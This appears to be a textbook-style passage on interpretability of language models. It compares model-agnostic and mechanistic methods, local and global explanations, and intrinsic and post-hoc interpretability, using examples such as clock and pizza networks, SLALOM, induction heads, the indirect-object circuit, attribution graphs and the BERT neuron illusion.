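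Partial access has the same weakness. When He and colleagues recorded only three of the four units, mechanisms that differed by up to 1.13 bits on the same measure produced identical one-step recordings. Even full access may not be enough, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a small network that several incompatible algorithms fit perfectly.

The argument still allows an analyst to use inputs and outputs to refute a claim about an algorithm, because one wrong prediction is enough. Inputs and outputs can also support such a claim if the analyst already has good reason to believe that only a few algorithms are possible.

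### Clock and pizza networks

The best-known example of networks getting the same answers by different procedures comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such sums with the numbers 0 to 58. A network with ordinary attention seemed to use the clock procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight every position equally, the network still reached 100% accuracy, but apparently by another procedure, which they named the pizza.

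Both procedures place each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 lies at 60 degrees and 4 at 120, and the clock procedure adds the angles to get 180 degrees, the position of 6. Attention computes the products of sines and cosines needed to add the angles.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 3 o'clock. The midpoint between 1 and 5, which also add up to 6, lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on the clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9 o'clock. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the nearest line. The area around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. This procedure requires absolute values instead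 of products, and a network can easily build an absolute value from two rectifiers.

For a single circle, the logits for a candidate answer c are:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as these four sums on the 12-hour clock show.

| Sum | Answer | Clock logit for the answer | Pizza logit for the answer |
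|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 + 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The centre lies on every line, so a single pizza cannot solve such sums. Networks solve them by using several circles with different frequencies, because different pairs are opposite on each circle. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in their pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

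The two networks therefore agree on every answer but not on the logits. The argument from equal functions still applies to anyone who sees only the answers, but someone who sees the logits can check whether the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure on which 0 means that the difference completely determines the logit. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. The measure uses only inputs and outputs, so it is model-agnostic by Molnar's definition, and they treat it as the decisive sign of a pizza network. A second measure needs internal access because it compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two numbers' embeddings. These gradients were 99.37% similar in the pizza network and 33.36% in the clock network.

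This does not refute the argument, because networks with different logits compute different functions. Two systems that compute the same function are still easy to find. For example, a lookup table that stores 59 logits for each of the 3,481 possible input pairs could match the pizza network's outputs exactly without containing a circle.

Nobody expects training to produce exactly that table, so the logits are evidence. But they only help an analyst choose between candidates, and Zhong and colleagues found their candidates by studying the networks' internals. Their list is also incomplete. Only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions for later study. Even the extra factor in the logits can come from more than one circuit. They prove that it appears in any linear combination of the two numbers' sines and cosines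 that treats the numbers alike, so they identify the pizza algorithm by its output pattern, not by its circuit.

Later work disputes that there were two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped neurons by frequency and found that, just before the rectifier, each group's activations formed a filled disc in both networks, as the pizza procedure predicts, and not the thin circle of a clock. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes that each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, which excludes the clock's products, but they report that trained networks satisfy this assumption closely. The logits of the two released networks still differ, so the disagreement is over whether that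 difference amounts to a different algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, suggest how both sides could be right. They treat clock and pizza as two implementations of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer is where these sets of possibilities overlap. The researchers compare this to a standard graph-search method, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue.

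Whether two networks run different algorithms thus depends on how detailed the description is. At the most abstract level, "the network adds numbers modulo 59" is a claim about the function, and inputs and outputs can establish it. The argument from equal functions applies to more detailed descriptions, and it doesn't depend on the clock. All 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained solved their task perfectly, but the smallest set of hidden units carrying the relevant information had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

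### Why additive scores fit transformers badly

A model-agnostic method can run on a model and still describe its outputs poorly. Many such methods use a surrogate model, a simpler model that an analyst fits to the original model's outputs and interprets instead. LIME, for example, deletes random words from a text, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model with one weight per word. This surrogate is additive, meaning that each word contributes a fixed amount and the surrogate's output is the sum of those amounts.

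Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that simple transformers cannot behave like additive models, except in trivial cases. They consider a transformer that classifies texts, for instance as positive or negative reviews, and returns the log odds of the positive class. If an additive model assigns the word "perfect" the weight w and has a constant term b, it gives the text "perfect" log odds of b + w and the text "perfect perfect" log odds of b + 2w.

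In the transformer, an attention head averages value vectors with weights that sum to one. With one "perfect", it puts a weight of 1 on the value vector v and returns v. With two, the keys are identical, so each copy gets a weight of ½:

½v + ½v = v

The head returns the same vector for both texts. The transformer adds this vector to a running vector that is also the same, since it starts as the embedding of "perfect" in both cases. All later steps then have the same input, so the log odds are equal. They can match the additive model only if b + w = b + 2w, which means w is zero.

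Adding layers does not help, because after the first layer every position in both texts holds the same vector, so every later layer again averages identical copies. The proof also covers transformers with several heads per layer and additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are transformers whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

A trained model behaved much as the proof predicts. Leemann and colleagues report these log odds from a four-layer version of BERT, a transformer often used for classifying text:

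| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

To fit the first two rows, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 2.5 in first position and 0 in second position. With a weight of −2.6 for "worst" in first position, it then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT returns 0.0.

They propose a surrogate called SLALOM that imitates the averaging. It gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t):

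F = α₁v(t₁) + α₂v(t₂) + …, where αᵢ = exp s(tᵢ) / (exp s(t₁) + exp s(t₂) + …)

In SLALOM, a token's value is the output for that token alone, and its importance determines how much it counts beside other tokens. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importance, SLALOM predicts 2.5 for "perfect perfect" and −0.05 for "worst perfect", both close to BERT's outputs. If "perfect" had three times the weight of "worst", the prediction for "worst perfect" would be ¾ × 2.5 − ¼ × 2.6, or about 1.2. In a real film review, the word "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

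To measure fidelity, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from real reviews and used each method's scores to predict how the output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. The advantage varies between models. With twelve-layer models on artificial data, SLALOM's squared error was 0.19 on BERT, compared with 0.45 for a linear surrogate, and 0.20 on GPT-2, compared with 0.26. In a standard test that deletes tokens in order of their scores, SLALOM did only about as well as SHAP, a widely used method that approximates Shapley values. That test depends only on how the tokens are ranked, not on the size of their scores. The researchers list it under "faithfulness metrics", although, like the fidelity test, it concerns the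 model's outputs and not the process that produces them.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that represent each token's position in a transformer. With them, two copies of "perfect" no longer have identical vectors, so the averages can differ. Leemann and colleagues answer that the feed-forward layers would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are too many texts for a network of realistic size to do this. This is a plausibility argument, though their experiments with unmodified models support it. The proof also concerns exact equality on all texts, whereas LIME only needs a good approximation for variants of one text. The removal test is better evidence for that purpose because it compares the methods on such variants.

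The proof also undermines a common reading of Shapley values, but the values themselves remain meaningful because they exist for any function. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when an analyst adds the tokens in every possible order. If BERT's output for an empty text were 0, each word in "perfect perfect" would have a Shapley value of 1.25, because adding "perfect" raises the output by 2.5 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second. The two values correctly sum to 2.5, but it would be wrong to read them as the effect of deleting a word, since deleting one "perfect" leaves the output at 2.5 instead of lowering it by 1.25.

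SLALOM is hard to classify as model-agnostic or model-specific. It needs only a model's outputs, and its inventors, who call it model-agnostic, also tried it on GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. But they designed it around the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, and recommend it only for models with attention-like behaviour. On Mamba, a language model without attention, its importance scores were slightly worse than chance at predicting which words human readers had marked as relevant (0.437, where 0.5 is chance). On the transformer BLOOM, they scored 0.712. SLALOM's design therefore draws on knowledge of how transformers compute, but its scores describe how a model's output depends on its input. It gives each token a single importance score, which does not correspond to any one of the many attention heads in a deep transformer.

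### Inputs, training data and components

Model-agnostic and mechanistic methods arguably also belong to one family. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that attribute a model's output to its input features, training examples or internal components. Separate communities developed these methods, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they rely on the same three techniques.

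| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image with a grey square | Retrain without one example | Patch an activation |
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to each pixel | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change the model, without retraining it. Attribution patching similarly uses a gradient to estimate the effect of each patch without running it separately. Datamodels and COAR work like LIME, but their linear models use different inputs to predict the output. Datamodels use which training examples were included, and COAR uses which model components were left intact.

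The methods also share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. For example, if the output depends on at least one of two copies of "perfect" being present, deleting either copy alone changes nothing. An attention head can also seem unimportant under ablation because another head does the same job. The usual remedy is to test combinations and average the results, as Shapley values do, but this takes a lot of computation for both words and heads.

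This is a good reason to teach the techniques together. A student who understands why LIME deletes words at random already understands most of COAR. Their results differ, however. Two models that compute the same function always get the same input scores, but their components can get different scores, so only component scores can help distinguish their algorithms. Even component scores don't fully describe an algorithm. They could identify the neurons that matter for modular addition, but not whether those neurons multiply cosines or take absolute values. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe component attribution as one branch of mechanistic interpretability.

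Training examples raise a separate problem for the textbook taxonomy. An analyst can retrain a model without one example and compare the predictions while treating each model as a black box. The result describes how the model came to be, rather than its internal process or the function it computes. Two models that compute the same function may have learned from different data.

### Objections from Søgaard

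Søgaard (2021) reviews ten taxonomies in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* and objects that state-of-the-art models are "moving targets", so what counts as model-specific changes with them. He asks how to classify a method that applies to every known model but not to every possible one. If all language models were transformers, a method that reads attention weights would run on all of them, but it would become model-specific once someone built a model without attention, such as Mamba.

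This is a problem for definitions based on range. Definitions based on access avoid it, since reading attention weights requires internal access no matter how many models have them. Molnar defines model-agnostic methods by access, but he doesn't define model-specific methods that way.

Søgaard also considers the distinction partly redundant. He defines an intrinsic method as one that produces its explanations through training together with the model, so it has to suit the model's architecture. Every model-agnostic method must therefore be post-hoc. This counts against Molnar's earlier taxonomy, which treats intrinsic versus post-hoc and agnostic versus specific as separate questions. The tree in the third edition avoids the redundancy because it divides only post-hoc methods into agnostic and specific.

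His remaining objection is that model-agnostic methods are all based on input features, so a further label for the form of their results adds little. This reliance on input features seriously limits what the methods can show about language models. Without access to activations, a method cannot identify which internal features a model uses. Even SLALOM, which imitates attention, returns scores for tokens.

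## Local and global explanations

SLALOM's scores apply to one text at a time, so they are local in the textbook sense. For tabular data, a local explanation covers one row and a global explanation covers all rows. Claims about a transformer's internals are harder to classify because they also differ in how much of the model they cover. A claim may hold for every possible text but concern only two attention heads, or it may describe a computation through every layer for a single prompt.

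### Two definitions

In *Methods Overview*, Molnar calls an explanation local if it is about one prediction and global if it is about a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Søgaard instead classifies methods by how they work, calling a method global if it includes at least one inductive function and local otherwise. An inductive function is a step that fits parameters by minimising some objective over a sample. Probing is global because it fits the probe's parameters to many examples. Calculating the gradient for one text doesn't fit any parameters, so that method is local.

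Søgaard wanted a rule that would settle disputed cases. He found six methods that more than one survey had classified, and the surveys disagreed about four of them. Some of the confusion arises because an analyst can average any local method's results over a dataset to describe the whole model. Søgaard would still call such a method local.

The two definitions classify permutation importance differently. Molnar counts it as global, but it is local under Søgaard's rule because shuffling a column doesn't fit any parameters. Søgaard could defend this classification by saying that the method calculates how much worse the prediction for one day gets with another day's temperature, and that the analyst then averages the results across days.

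LIME explains a single prediction, so Molnar counts it as local. But it does this by fitting a surrogate model, which would make it global if Søgaard's rule were read literally. Søgaard still lists it as local. He may be relying on his remark that global methods typically need a representative sample of data, since LIME uses only variants of a single text. His rule agrees with his list if that condition is added.

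Søgaard also concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful, since local methods read off quantities without imitating anything. By "unfaithful" he means that the fitted function misses its target, which is closer to low fidelity. People can still misinterpret a quantity that a local method has calculated correctly.

### Induction heads

Three well-known results about transformers show how differently mechanistic claims can generalise. The oldest concerns induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) described. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". This takes two attention heads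 in different layers:

1. At the position of "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before it and adds information about "Aunt" to the running vector. The vector at "Sally" now carries a record of the preceding token.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query that matches the keys of positions whose preceding token was "Aunt". It therefore gives most of its attention to "Sally".
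3. The induction head copies information about "Sally" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Sally".

One layer is not enough, because the embedding of "Sally" is the same whatever comes before it, so without the first step the head would have nothing to match. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of Elhage and colleagues' results, a model with no attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow the current one. One layer lets it also learn patterns that skip over tokens, and induction heads appear with two layers.

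Researchers can partly read this mechanism from the weights, without running the model on any text. Let x be the running vector at the current position and y the one at an earlier position. The head computes an attention score from both, and if it attends only to the earlier position, it adds a vector that depends on y:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

added vector = W_O W_V y

The matrices stay fixed after training. W_Q and W_K determine where the head attends, and their product is called the QK circuit. W_V and W_O determine what it passes on, and their product is called the OV circuit. To check for copying, a researcher can substitute each token's embedding for y and multiply the vector the head adds by the model's last matrix to get logits. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, showing how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. If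 the largest values lie on the diagonal, the head copies the token it attends to. Checking the matching step requires a longer product that includes the earlier head's weights.

This theory works best in the small models for which Elhage and colleagues developed it. Zhao and colleagues point out that it covers models with two attention layers and leaves out feed-forward layers. For larger models, researchers rely more on experiments, such as manipulating induction heads and observing how this changes the model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

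If an induction head's behavior can be read from the weights, the explanation covers any text with a repeated token, including nonsense. But it describes only the head's contribution to the output. If a model had learned from its training data that "Aunt" usually precedes "May", other components could outweigh the head, and the explanation of the head would still be true.

### The indirect-object circuit

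Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained a larger piece of behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Barez and colleagues list this circuit among the studies that extended the search for circuits from image models to language models. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups, and its main steps are as follows:

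1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads are among them.
2. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. The later heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling templates with different names, places and objects. They measured how much higher the logit was for the indirect object than for the repeated name, averaged over many sentences. Their claim therefore covers a family of inputs that is much broader than a single prompt but much narrower than English as a whole. It doesn't establish how GPT-2 handles a story that calls Mary "she" or one where three people exchange gifts.

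An average over the family can also hide differences within it. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit difference on half of the templates and nothing on the other half, while another head adds 2 on all of them. Both have an average effect of 2, but only the second has the same effect on every template.

The circuit also describes only part of what its heads do. Induction heads help detect a repeated name here, whereas in the previous example they predicted the next token. Ameisen and colleagues observe that components as large as attention heads play many unrelated roles across different texts, which is one reason they looked for smaller parts.

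### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a language model computes the next token for one prompt. Its nodes are the units of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding its own input, a transcoder reproduces a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so its units can take the layer's place. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a unit reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xˡ for the running vector at layer l, aˡ for the activations of the units there and ŷˡ for the reconstructed output of the feed-forward layer:

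aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ a¹ + W_dec²→ˡ a² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ aˡ

Ameisen and colleagues call the model with these substitutions a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had 10 million units, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding because they included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

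A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between each reconstructed output and the true one, and they freeze the attention patterns at the values that the original model computed for that prompt. They also freeze the normalisation steps. The outputs now match exactly, and the input to each unit is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

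contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

This has the same form as a term in the bike regression. But the weight from s to t includes paths through attention heads, so it can change with every prompt. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. They also group units with related meanings by hand.

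*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million units. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, units for "Dallas" activate units for "Texas", and units for "capital" activate units that promote the name of some capital. Together, the "Texas" units and the capital-name units activate units that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

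The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" units weakened the "Texas" units but had little effect on the units that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found a similar graph, with "California" units where the "Texas" units had been. When they inhibited the "Texas" units in the original prompt and activated the "California" units, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the second step works for more than one state, which could not be established from the Dallas graph alone.

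Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample and as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They write that even in these cases, their account captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Freezing the attention patterns causes some of the failures. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to units that promote "Sally". It leaves out why the model attended to that token, which the older account of induction heads explains. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as "a kind of regression". Similarly, when Claude chooses option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but does not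 show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

### What a claim covers

How many inputs a claim covers is independent of how much of the model it covers. The account of an induction head applies to far more texts than the Dallas graph does, but it includes only two heads, while the graph includes units from many layers. Claims also generalize beyond a single input in different ways. The account of the indirect-object circuit is based on averages over sentences, but an induction head's copying can be derived from the weights, without choosing any sentences.

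| Result | Inputs covered | Part of the model covered | Kind of statement | Molnar's definitions | Søgaard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head, read from the weights | Any text with a repeated token | Two heads | About weights | Neither | Local |
| Indirect-object circuit | Sentences from the templates | 26 of 144 heads | Average effects | Global for this group of inputs | Local |
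| Attribution graph for the Dallas prompt | One prompt | Selected units across layers, with attention patterns taken as given | Activations times weights | Local | Global |

The last two columns extend the definitions to results that Molnar and Søgaard do not discuss. Reading an induction head from its weights neither explains an individual prediction nor averages over a dataset, so it fits neither of Molnar's categories. It is local under Søgaard's rule because the researcher fits no parameters. The indirect-object circuit is local for the same reason. An automated search that learned which heads to keep would probably count as global, as pruning attention heads does on Søgaard's list. The Dallas graph is global because it depends on a transcoder trained on a large sample of text.

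Under Søgaard's rule, only the result that covers a single prompt counts as "global". The distinction is useful, since an unrepresentative training sample could distort the transcoder and every graph built from it. But his labels will mislead students who want to know how far a finding generalises. Molnar's definitions are more helpful to them for the second and third results, but do not classify the first as either local or global.

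### Are mechanistic explanations global?

Other researchers, like Zhao and colleagues, treat "mechanistic" and "global" as near synonyms. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, divide the field into mechanistic interpretability, which concerns a model's inner workings, and local explainability, which concerns its predictions for particular tasks. They also report that Singh and colleagues use the label "global/mechanistic explanation" for explanations of an entire language model.

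But none of the three results explains a whole model. The Dallas graph concerns a single prediction, so it would belong on both sides of Atakishiyev and colleagues' division. The label was easier to defend when most circuits concerned a whole task, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their own focus on individual prompts as somewhat unusual.

Other researchers classify similar work as local for reasons unrelated to the number of inputs. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of research on neurons and directions, classifies all the methods it has reviewed so far as local and notes that they consider only the most salient neurons. "Local" here seems to refer to a small part of the model. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a local circuit explains an internal feature rather than the model's output.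 By that usage, the part of the Dallas graph that explains why the "Texas" units became active is local, but the graph as a whole is not.

Readers of this literature therefore have to work out whether "local" refers to one prompt, a few neurons or an intermediate step. Stating what an explanation covers, for example "two heads, any text with a repeated token", avoids the problem.

### Neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

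Even a claim about what a neuron does in general can depend on which texts a researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top results from 164,246 Quora questions included several about the meaning of song titles. The top results from 58,645 Wikipedia sentences included some that began with a date and described a historical event. The top results from 198,085 sentences in novels included some that described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

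A researcher who had only the Quora questions would probably have labelled this a neuron for song titles. The label would summarise the neuron's behaviour across a whole dataset, as Molnar's definition of a global method requires, but it would fail on the next dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top results or random. The sets came from the three collections and another sample of Wikipedia.

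| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top results for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top results for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top results is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron or direction to represent anything in particular.

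The researchers explain the effect mainly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and the four datasets occupy regions of its activation space distinct enough for a simple linear classifier to mostly tell them apart. In any direction, the most extreme sentences of a dataset are likely to be neighbours and therefore alike. But the extreme sentences of another dataset lie in a different region and resemble each other in a different way. Annotator error may add to the effect.

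They therefore distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept forms a cluster but has no such direction. As a rough test, they checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. This held for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the first Wikipedia dataset, but only 7.4% in both, so many of the trends in one dataset did not hold in the other.

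The problem may be less severe for some neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that each promote one particular next token and argues that these should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Its examples come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples comes from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

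The first part of this defence is stronger than the second. A neuron's output weights don't change with the dataset, so they can partly support the claim that it promotes a certain token. A claim about when the neuron activates depends on which texts researchers have searched, as do the labels of many units in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues draw their example texts from several public datasets and look at weaker activations as well as the strongest, which reduces the risk of a misleading label but doesn't remove it.

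### From single prompts to general accounts

Transcoder units are the same for every prompt, so researchers could try to read the connections between them directly from the weights instead of from a separate graph for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between two units as the dot product of what the first writes, summed over the layers in between, and what the second reads. This number doesn't depend on the prompt, but they found most of these connections hard to interpret.

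One reason is interference. Millions of units write to and read from the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection. In the earlier example of three directions in two dimensions, a unit that writes along (1, 0) has a virtual weight of −0.5 with a unit that reads along (−0.5, 0.87). If one unit responds to court citations and the other to board games, they may never be active on the same text, in which case the weight never affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a unit that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected units had no clear relation to games.

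The other reason is that a virtual weight covers only the direct path through the residual stream at one position, while units also influence each other across positions through attention heads. The strength of that influence depends on where the heads attend, which changes with the prompt. Calculating a weight for every possible head would not be enough without an explanation of what determines where the heads attend.

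To reduce the interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source unit s is when the target unit t is active. With E for an average over a large set of texts, the adjusted weight is:

V × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

If the two units are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. For the unit that promotes names of games, the adjustment removed many unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones, such as the one with a unit for ultimate frisbee. A simpler version of the adjustment resembles averaging the attribution graphs of many prompts, although it covers only the direct paths. The result depends on the texts as well as the original weights, just as permutation importance depends on the days in the bike data.

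The adjustment also hides inhibition. Lindsey and colleagues found that units for familiar names suppress units that represent being unable to answer a question. Where the suppression is complete, the two kinds of unit are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection determines whether the model attempts an answer.

Restricting the inputs has worked better. In the graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the sum's last digit and its approximate size along separate paths. Units on one path respond to a 6 and a 9 as last digits and promote answers ending in 5. The other path yields an estimate near 92, and together they give 95. The researchers tested this by reversing the activation of the units for a last digit of 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. The same intervention on the units for 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, so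 they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

They then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the units that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these units made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Researchers can plot a unit's activation for every pair of numbers in this domain, so its description doesn't depend on a sample. Lindsey and colleagues also found some of the same addition units active in quite different contexts that require addition.

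Most tasks have too many possible inputs to list in full, but researchers can compare graphs from different prompts and look for shared units and connections. Lindsey and colleagues caution that this gives only a lower bound on how general a mechanism is, because feature splitting can make the same mechanism appear as different units in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no unit active on all twelve. Smaller transcoders seem to have more general units, but they capture less of the model's computation.

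## Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability

Researchers had to train a transcoder on a finished language model before they could build the Dallas graph. The graph is therefore post-hoc under the textbook taxonomy, as is nearly all other mechanistic work on transformers. But researchers present circuits as descriptions of the model's own computation, the kind of description people normally expect from an intrinsically interpretable model.

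In *Methods Overview*, Molnar attributes intrinsic interpretability to the learning algorithm, which must search only among interpretable models. Ordinary least squares, for example, can only return a linear regression. Post-hoc methods are applied after training.

Molnar admits that the line between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability is blurry. One of his examples is logistic regression, which textbooks usually call intrinsically interpretable. An analyst has to exponentiate its weights to see how they affect the odds of an outcome. A weight of 0.7 multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, for each one-unit increase in the input. This raises a probability of 10% to about 18%, but a probability of 50% to about 67%. Summarising the effect on probabilities therefore takes a further calculation, which resembles a post-hoc method because it would also work on other models.

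### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Søgaard objects that "post-hoc" means different things for local and global methods. A local method, such as computing the gradient for one text, is post-hoc because it comes after inference on that text. A global method, such as a probe, is post-hoc because it comes after the model's training and adds a training phase of its own. He concludes that any taxonomy that uses both the local/global and intrinsic/post-hoc distinctions is inconsistent.

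A mechanistic method can be post-hoc in one sense but not the other. Researchers can calculate a gradient halfway through training, but only after the model has processed a text. They can also identify an induction head from a trained model's weights without running the model on any text. The Dallas graph is post-hoc in both senses, because researchers trained the transcoder after the model and built the graph after the model had processed the prompt.

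"Inconsistent" may be too strong, because a textbook could choose one meaning and apply it to every method. Søgaard's borderline cases are harder to settle. If researchers train a probe together with the model during its last pass through the data, the probe is neither clearly intrinsic nor clearly post-hoc. TracIn is also a borderline case, because it estimates how training examples influenced a prediction by using copies of the model saved at several points during training. Søgaard thinks such methods lie on a continuum, which two labels cannot represent.

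### Lipton's division

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses an older division that does not depend on timing. It separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. Lipton describes three forms of transparency.

- A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. For decision trees, this depends on whether the person has to grasp the whole tree or only one prediction. A tree with 20 levels of splits can have over a million endpoints, but each prediction takes only 20 comparisons.
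- A model has decomposability if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives inputs such as old age.
- A model has algorithmic transparency if people understand its learning algorithm, for example because they can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Linear models have this property, but deep networks do not.

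Lipton therefore denies that linear models and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable as a class. A regression with thousands of inputs may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. The three forms are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies them to decision trees and to short formulas that a program finds by searching for a fit to the data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, since a person can calculate the output of a four-neuron network by hand without knowing what any neuron represents.

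Language models are far from simulatable. GPT-2 small has more than a hundred million parameters, so a person who did one multiplication per second would need over three years to predict one token. Language models also lack algorithmic transparency. Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly aim for decomposability, and try to find parts of the model that they can explain separately.

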